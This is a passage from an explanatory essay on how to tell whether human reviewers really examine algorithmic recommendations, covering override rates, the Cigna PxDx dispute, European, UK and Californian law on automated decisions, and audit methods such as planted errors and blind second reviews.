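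The foundation opposes this use of AI, but the letters are harder to dismiss because they come from the agency that runs the program. They show that Medicare was watching the companies closely, but they do not establish whether the clinicians examined the cases they denied, since a backlog can also build up when reviewers are careful.

### Override rates in public agencies

Public officials seldom overrule algorithmic tools, at least where figures have been published. RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend or become violent, and prison staff use it when considering matters such as leave and parole. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases. In Spain, VioGén estimates the danger to women who report abuse by a partner, and the police use the estimate to decide how much protection to offer. Eticas, a group that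 audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the program's rating about 95% of the time.

Poland's figure was much lower. From 2014 its job centers used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Explanations included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

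| Tool | What it recommends | Share of cases in which officials departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi (Catalonia) | A prisoner's risk level | 3.2% |
| VioGén (Spain) | The danger to a woman who has reported abuse | About 5% |
| Profiling of the unemployed (Poland) | The category of help for a jobseeker | 0.58% |

The Spanish rates are not alarming by themselves. The most accurate professional in the earlier worked example overrode the tool in 3% of cases, so a prison officer who overrides RisCanvi only for a good, specific reason could do so at a rate close to 3.2%. Officers using VioGén could raise a woman's rating but not lower it, so an officer who thought half the ratings were too high could not have recorded that view.

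The Polish rate is harder to defend. The profile came from a short interview, while the clerk had met the person and could ask further questions, so clerks should often have known something decisive that was missing from the profile. Some clerks may have corrected the result by changing an answer in the interview, which would not have counted as an override, but if they did not, their review contributed almost nothing.

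Britain's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on and how. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 indicated that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted it. The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules to prioritize work and that a person remains responsible for every decision, but this does not address the extra work of rejecting a recommendation.

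### How workload produces acceptance

An honest official can end up accepting nearly every recommendation. In a hypothetical case, an official has 400 minutes a day to review recommendations, one in ten of which is wrong. Opening a file and approving it takes one minute. Examining it properly takes five and always reveals any error. Rejecting a recommendation takes another ten minutes because the official must write down the reasons. The official examines as many files as possible and approves the rest.

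| Files per day | Files examined | Errors caught | Errors missed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 6 | 4 | 6% |
| 200 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 2% |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0% |

With 100 files, the official examines 60 (300 minutes), approves 40 unread (40 minutes) and writes six explanations (60 minutes). With 200 files, opening the additional ones leaves less time for examination. The override rate falls from 6% to 2%, although the official is just as diligent and the tool is no more accurate. A manager who saw only the rate might conclude that the tool had improved and assign more files.

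Targets can make this worse over time. A manager may base next year's target on this year's average time per file. Because that average includes files that staff approved unread, the target leaves too little time to read every file. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who opened every file would have looked slower than colleagues who didn't.

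One-sided paperwork has a fairly modest effect on time in this example. Without the ten-minute explanations, the official could examine 75 of 100 files instead of 60. The larger effect is probably on doubtful cases. To disagree with a recommendation that seems slightly more likely to be wrong than right, an official has to spend ten minutes defending a view that a supervisor may reject, whereas agreeing takes no time and requires no defense. If the official agrees, the record will not show the doubt.

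A medical board could require reviewers to give a short reason when they agree with the software as well as when they disagree, but in an office this busy that might only produce hundreds of identical sentences. It would be better to reduce the number of files, or to let the software decide simple cases openly so that people have time for the others. The first change costs money and the second requires the agency to admit that nobody reviews some decisions, which helps explain why agencies prefer a quick signature.

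### When the law counts a human review

European data-protection law has dealt with token reviews for longer than American law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law. An organization might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve", so that the decision is not *solely* automated.

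Under guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If an organization routinely applies automated profiles to people and no human has any real influence on the result, its decisions still count as automated.

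The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. On that view, the woman would have had no remedy, because SCHUFA made no decision and the bank did not know how the score worked.

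*SCHUFA* makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who signs the decision, but "draws strongly" is a vague test. A careful radiologist who follows an excellent program in 97% of cases also draws strongly on it. The ruling makes most sense if it depends on whether the human's examination could have changed the result. The EU court did not say this, because the German court had already described how decisive the score was.

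The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Assessing this requires considering how far the decision rests on profiling. The act permits more automated decisions than the GDPR, as long as people can find out about them, contest them and obtain human intervention, so organizations in Britain have less reason to pretend that a person decided.

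California's privacy regulations contain the most practical definition of human involvement. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. A business avoids the rules only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. Like the old English rule against surrendering discretion, the definition requires real authority, but it also requires the person to examine the output.

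Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties would probably apply to tools like VioGén, because the act's list of high-risk systems includes those that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems on that list.

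None of these laws sets a minimum time per case, which is probably wise, since an easy file may take seconds. But an organization can then meet most of the requirements on paper by hiring qualified people, training them and giving them the power to disagree, even if it has too few staff for them to have time to use that power. Only the AI Act's reference to "support" comes close to addressing staffing.

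### Applying the tests to PxDx

Cigna's PxDx process is a useful case for the tests because both sides have described it in some detail. However, the European rules do not govern Cigna's American claims, and California's privacy law exempts most of the medical information that insurers hold.

| What the tests ask | Former employees' account | Cigna's account |
|---|---|---|
| Was the reviewer competent? | Yes, a doctor | Yes, a doctor |
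| Could the reviewer change the result? | In practice they signed batches | Yes, they approved a denial only if they agreed |
| What did the reviewer consider? | No patient records | The codes, the coverage policy and other basic information |
| How long did it take? | 1.2 seconds on average, according to internal records | The 1.2-second figure is inaccurate |

By the former employees' account, PxDx fails every version of the test because the doctors did not analyze anything, even though they had the training and perhaps the formal authority to refuse a denial. Under *SCHUFA*, the software's matching result would itself be the decision.

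Cigna's account is a closer case, and the outcome depends on what information was relevant. If a coverage policy bases payment only on the diagnosis code, a doctor who has checked the code and the policy has considered everything relevant. But Cigna also told the court that its medical directors "can and would overturn" denials if an appeal included information showing medical necessity, which means such information can change the result. A doctor who sees only the codes lacks it, so the first review probably fails the GDPR guidelines' requirement to consider all the relevant data.

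Cigna could reply that it can consider only what the patient's doctor sends, and that an appeal is the proper time to send more. That is reasonable if patients know what is missing and do appeal, but Cigna expected 95% of them not to. It could have met the standard more easily by asking for the missing facts before denying the claim, at least for medical tests that patients often need for reasons the codes do not show.

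### Whether the signer or the employer is at fault

The lawsuits name companies rather than the doctors who signed, because the claims rest on promises the insurers made in the coverage documents. Data-protection law also places its duties mainly on organizations. Medical boards, by contrast, discipline doctors and do not regulate insurers.

In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state's board could review an insurer's medical director's refusal to approve gallbladder surgery that the patient's own doctors recommended. The court found that the refusal was a medical decision, rejecting the argument that it was a business decision about payment. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the ruling, and it is not always clear that a board can discipline an insurer's doctor. But the reasoning applies well to PxDx, because an insurer that uses a doctor's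 signature to show that a denial is medical cannot easily say that the doctor was not practicing medicine.

One way to divide the blame is to ask whether the most conscientious doctor available could have examined the cases in the time allowed. If so, the signer is mainly at fault. At Cigna, such a doctor would have had ten seconds per claim even while working on nothing else. To give each of the 121,000 claims one minute, Cigna would have needed about six full-time doctors for those two months. If the scorecard is accurate, the main breach was the employer's, because no individual doctor could have made up that shortage by trying harder.

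The doctor is still responsible, because anyone who signs a letter calling a test medically unnecessary implies that they have considered whether the patient needs it. A doctor who has not done so can refuse to sign, ask for the letter to state that software matched the codes, or report the practice. A heavy workload did not excuse the chief engineer who sealed unreviewed plans, and a medical director who signs 50 denials in ten seconds knows just as well that no one has reviewed them.

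Unlike a physician, a Polish job-center clerk did not give the public a professional's assurance by putting their name on a profile. A junior official who fears a supervisor also has less power to refuse than a physician with a license and other job prospects. Most of the responsibility for clerks changing only 0.58% of profiles therefore lies with the ministry that designed the system and the managers who left clerks too little time. But a clerk who noticed that a profile was plainly wrong and left it unchanged would still have been at fault.

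When an insurer hires naviHealth, or Medicare hires a WISeR company, the organization that owes the patient a decision no longer employs the person who signs it. But the organization still chooses the contractor, sets the terms of payment and can demand records of how long reviews take. If it pays more for denials and never asks about the reviews, it shares responsibility for what the contractor's clinicians sign.

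## How to tell rubber-stamping from justified agreement

A court, medical board or manager who suspects rubber-stamping usually has to work from records. These show what the program recommended and what the reviewer decided, but not what the reviewer was thinking. Courts rarely let a challenger question a judge or senior official about their thinking. Some records are still good evidence, and a manager can create better ones by planting errors for the reviewer to catch or having a second person repeat the review.

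### Four reviewers and one tool

Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them. Reviewer A never overrides it. Reviewer B overrides it 30 times, and the tool was wrong in 20 of those cases. Reviewer C also overrides it 30 times but picks the cases at random, so on average the tool was wrong in only 1.5 of them (30 × 0.05). Reviewer D overrides it 40 times, and the tool was wrong in 20 of those cases.

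| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Tool errors corrected | New errors introduced | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: never overrides | 100% | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| B: overrides 30, mostly rightly | 97% | 20 | 10 | 96% |
| C: overrides 30 at random | 97% | 1.5 | 28.5 | 92.3% |
| D: overrides 40, half of them rightly | 96% | 20 | 20 | 95% |

B and C agree with the tool equally often, but B improves the decisions and C makes them worse. A and D are equally accurate, but D found 20 of the tool's errors and A found none.

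A's 95% accuracy comes entirely from the tool. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) calls the success rate that people can reach on a test by handing in the AI's own output the "AI floor". A reviewer's overall accuracy means little until an auditor compares it with that floor.

It helps to look separately at the cases the tool got wrong. In those 50 cases, B and D are right 40% of the time, C 3% and A never. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports such a comparison for 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. One kind of AI assistance made people much more accurate on the questions the AI got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the ones it got wrong.

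### Agreement rates

An agreement rate is most useful when it is extreme and the auditor knows how often the tool is wrong. A short run without overrides doesn't show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. Even B would go 50 cases without an override about 22% of the time (0.97^50), and 100 cases about 5% of the time. A might also have read every file and missed the errors, or the files might not have revealed them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes indicators for human review of AI systems, therefore goes too far in claiming that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". But after 1,000 cases without an override, A owes the auditor an explanation. The tool's measured error rate is a better benchmark here than a general forecast such as Wisconsin's, that staff will disagree in about 10% of cases.

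An overall agreement rate can also hide rubber-stamping that affects only the people a program rejects. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up the successful candidates but rejects others with a click because of a low score. Suppose a program recommends interviewing 200 of 1,000 applicants. The manager studies those 200, drops 30 and rejects the other 800 without reading their applications. The manager agrees with the program on 97% of all applicants, but on 85% of those it recommended and 100% of those it did not.

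Agreement can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. An audit of only the first few months could mislead. Some organizations cannot calculate the agreement rate because, as *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) notes, workplace systems often do not link an AI's output to what a person later did with it.

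A manager worried by A's record might require everyone to override at least 3% of recommendations. A could comply by overriding at random, as C does, which would add about 27 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases. A could also make trivial changes, such as moving a follow-up appointment from twelve weeks to eleven. These would do less harm but would be no better evidence of judgment.

### Time per case

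Review times are strong evidence of rubber-stamping only when they are too short for a real review, as Cigna's disputed average of 1.2 seconds would be. An auditor can find the minimum time a review needs by timing how long a quick reader takes to read the documents the decision depends on.

Above that minimum, time is a weak signal. *Computed tomographic colonography* reports on radiologists who read more than 5,000 bowel scans. Those who took longer over the scans they ultimately called normal detected more polyps, but 16% more time was associated with only a 1% higher detection rate. There can also be a good reason for a short reading time. In a British lung-screening trial described in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, four radiologists averaged 7.0 to 12.4 minutes per scan on their own, and 6.2 to 8.6 minutes when they could see another reader's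 marks. They may have been faster because someone had already done part of the search, or because they searched less themselves, and it is impossible to tell which from the times alone.

Reviewers can easily pad their review times. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) describes a hospital that asked its 42 endoscopists to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the scope, which is when they look for polyps. Compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the doctors found no more polyps. Yet *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* shows that detection is higher in examinations with longer withdrawals. Both findings can be true, because careful doctors may take longer, but a minimum time doesn't make hurried doctors careful. In an office, a minimum review time may mostly lead reviewers to keep files open longer without reading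 them.

It is more useful to check whether the time a reviewer takes varies with the work. Someone who reads the files should usually take longer over sixty pages than over two, and longer still when two documents contradict each other.

### Evidence opened

If the computer log shows that a reviewer approved a recommendation without opening the file, and the reviewer had no other copy, the reviewer did not examine that case. No other measure proves as much about a single decision, and a record that the reviewer opened the file proves much less.

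An auditor should check which documents the reviewer opened, and whether they opened them before deciding. The best sign of independent judgment is that the reviewer looked at something the tool had not used, such as a letter from the applicant. ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* warns that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer can use only the same data as the system. This is a little too strict, because a person can find a misreading in the same data. But a reviewer who never looks further will miss every broken-leg case in which the decisive fact is outside that data.

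### Written reasons

A written reason is good evidence of independent judgment if it contains a true fact about the case that is absent from the program's explanation. However, a reviewer can ask a program to write such a reason. Timing sometimes exposes this, for example when 200 polished words appear three seconds after the reviewer opens the file, but the reviewer can hide it by waiting or retyping the text.

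Independent judgment is harder to fake in conversation. Peh and colleagues recommend measuring people's understanding with the AI switched off. A manager could similarly pick five of the day's approvals and ask the reviewer, without the program, what would have changed each decision. People who handle a hundred files a day forget most of them, so one blank answer means little, but a reviewer who can never answer probably did not think the decisions through. A manager or medical board can ask such questions much more freely than a court can.

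A view that the reviewer records before seeing the recommendation is better still. The software has to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded that view. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often it differs from the machine's answer. British mammography systems let the second of two readers look up the first reader's opinion, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, so even a formally blind reviewer may have seen the other opinion first. Reviewers can also type "approve" every time, so the auditor should check that the entries vary with the facts.

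### Outcomes of overrides

B's overrides are right 67% of the time (20 of 30), and C's only 5%, which is the tool's error rate. An override record well above 5% shows that the reviewer is spotting the tool's errors better than chance. A record above 50% shows that the overrides improve decisions, if both kinds of error are equally harmful. Thirty overrides are enough to tell B from C, because someone choosing at random would be right in six or more of them less than once in 200 tries.

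This measure depends on learning the right answer, which may take years or be impossible, as when the answer depends on what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Supervisors' reactions are a poor substitute, because a supervisor who reverses an override may be wrong. The measure also leaves out wrong recommendations that a reviewer accepted, and it cannot be used on A, who has no overrides to check.

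Even a correct override helps no one if it has no effect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterward whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. If managers reversed 25 of B's 30 overrides, B would still have exercised judgment, and the organization would be at fault for ignoring it.

### Planted errors

An auditor can test reviewers without waiting for outcomes by planting recommendations known to be wrong. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether people detect bad outputs and correctly override them. Such tests provide real evidence but take considerable expertise to run. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option organizations should consider.

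Airports have long used this method. Threat image projection adds prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that people are worse at finding threats when threats are rare, so the added images are meant to keep screeners alert and give them feedback as well as test them. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the European airport the researchers studied, screeners caught 88% of the added threats on average. That is good evidence that they look at the images, but weaker evidence that they would find a well-hidden bomb.

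Someone also has to collect the results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO 2016) found that in every year it examined, airports did not submit all their results to the national database.

**How many errors to plant.** B catches 40% of the tool's real errors. If an auditor plants 40 wrong recommendations that are about as hard to spot, B should catch about 16, C about 1 and A none. Ten planted errors would be enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, since B would have only a 0.6% chance of missing all ten (0.6^10). If a reviewer catches 16 of 40, the true catch rate could be from about 26% to 55%. Measuring it to within five points either way would take about 370 planted errors.

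Ordinary cases are much less informative because they contain few errors. An auditor would need about 6,700 cases from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A's 95% accuracy and B's 96%. The planted errors should also vary. Forty wrong dates would mostly show whether the reviewer checks dates, and Peh and colleagues point out that people who do well on one task often do much less well on another.

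A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 planted errors, so the test must also count wrong rejections. Peh and colleagues use signal detection theory to score checking tasks on both the errors people catch and the correct answers they wrongly reject. B and D should each catch 16 of the planted errors, but D wrongly rejects twice as many of the tool's correct recommendations.

Reviewers may recognize planted recommendations because they look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport images, and the screeners judged that 34% had a badly placed object or an unrealistic scenario. They saw these problems in 65% of the images in which the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those in which it had added one to a bag. If 14 of the 40 planted recommendations looked fake, A could catch those 14 without examining any case,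 and would appear nearly as good as B.

The Houston Forensic Science Center tests its analysts with fake evidence made to look like real casework. Quality staff send it through the police property room, with a target of 5% of each section's monthly casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 of these tests satisfactorily and recognized 51 as tests. The details that gave tests away included handwriting too neat for a police officer and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would naturally hold it. Analysts get a gift card for correctly identifying a test and pay $1 for a wrong guess. The center uses their explanations to make better fakes, and quality staff have written some forms with their nondominant hands.

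An auditor could copy this and exclude from reviewers' scores any tests they recognized. Reviewers can be told that tests exist, but not which cases are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* cites evidence that analysts behave differently when they know they are being tested. The auditor must also keep planted errors from hurting anyone, either by using invented applicants or by holding each decision until someone has corrected it.

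In Allegheny County, child-welfare hotline staff use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a software glitch that showed them some wrong scores. If they had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated reports with similar displayed scores at similar rates. But among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Staff also needed a supervisor's approval to decline a report marked "mandatory", yet they investigated only 57% of those the glitch had marked that way by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports marked "mandatory".

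This is good evidence that the staff were using other information. It does not show that they were right about the children, because a "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the tool should have calculated. An auditor elsewhere could use the same method even if the tool had no glitch, by checking whether decisions on cases with the same recommendation vary with facts the tool did not have.

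### Blind second reviews

A second person can also test a reviewer's approvals by deciding a sample of them without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. It matters that both are hidden. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* cites a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. For example, if informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. In Houston, the two examiners reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 blind firearms checks, then discussed and resolved all eight.

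*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* provides much more data, covering more than 1.1 million women screened in England. Second readers were more likely to recall a woman for more tests if they knew that the first reader wanted to. When they didn't know the first reader's opinion, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% when they did, but there was no clear effect on how many cancers the readers found. Seeing an earlier opinion can therefore make a review less independent without measurably harming the final result.

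Blind review can also measure what a second person adds. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first reader's recalls led to the detection of 616 cancers. The second reader recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. A hospital can decide whether finding those 82 cancers justifies recalling 530 women who did not have cancer.

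Agreement between two blind reviewers does not prove that they are right. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that when one examiner has wrongly ruled out a match, a second, independent examiner would repeat the error 19% of the time and disagree the other 81%. When two reviewers disagree, someone has to find out who was right before blaming the first.

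### Failing to examine and adding nothing

If an auditor finds that a reviewer did not examine the cases, the reviewer has breached the duty of independent judgment, even if every recommendation was correct. Examining the cases without improving the decisions is not in itself a breach. D examined the cases and found 20 errors but introduced 20 more, so D needs better feedback and a stricter test for overrides, not discipline. If nobody can improve on the tool's recommendations, the organization should ask whether it needs the review.

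A's record alone does not settle whether A breached the duty. An auditor can help settle it by planting two kinds of errors. Some should be obvious to anyone who reads the file, such as a medical report with another patient's name on it, to test whether A reads the file. Others should require skill to catch, to test whether A's review is worth having. If a careful reader notices 90% of the obvious errors, that reader would miss five or more out of ten only about once in 600 tests, so if A misses eight, A is probably not reading. If A catches the obvious errors but misses the difficult ones, the problem is more likely to be automation bias or a lack of skill.

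Results like these show reviewers' habits, which a manager can act on, but a patient challenging one denial needs evidence about that denial. Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person must be meaningfully involved in every decision, and occasional spot checks are not enough. Sampling is a sound way to audit reviewers, but it does not make the unread decisions human ones. The organization's records also matter, because under the ICO's older guidance, the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

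### A checklist, strongest evidence first

1. **Could the reviewer have examined this case?** An unopened file, or an approval faster than anyone could read it, is close to proof that the reviewer did not.
2. **Does the reviewer catch planted errors that are obvious from the file?** Missing most of ten is strong evidence of a habit of not looking.
3. **Did the reviewer record a view before seeing the recommendation?** This is good evidence of judgment if the software hid the recommendation and the views vary with the facts.
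4. **Would a blind second reviewer have approved the same cases?** Frequent disagreement is a reason to investigate, once someone has established who was right.
5. **Are the reviewer's overrides right more often than the tool is wrong?** If so, the reviewer is examining at least some cases.
6. **Can the reviewer explain the decision without the program?** An explanation in person is better evidence than a written reason, which a program may have supplied.
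7. **Do review times rise with the length and difficulty of the file?** Times that never vary are suspicious, but long ones prove little.
8. **How does the agreement rate compare with the tool's error rate, for approvals and denials separately?** Use this to choose which reviewers to examine more closely, not to decide who breached the duty.
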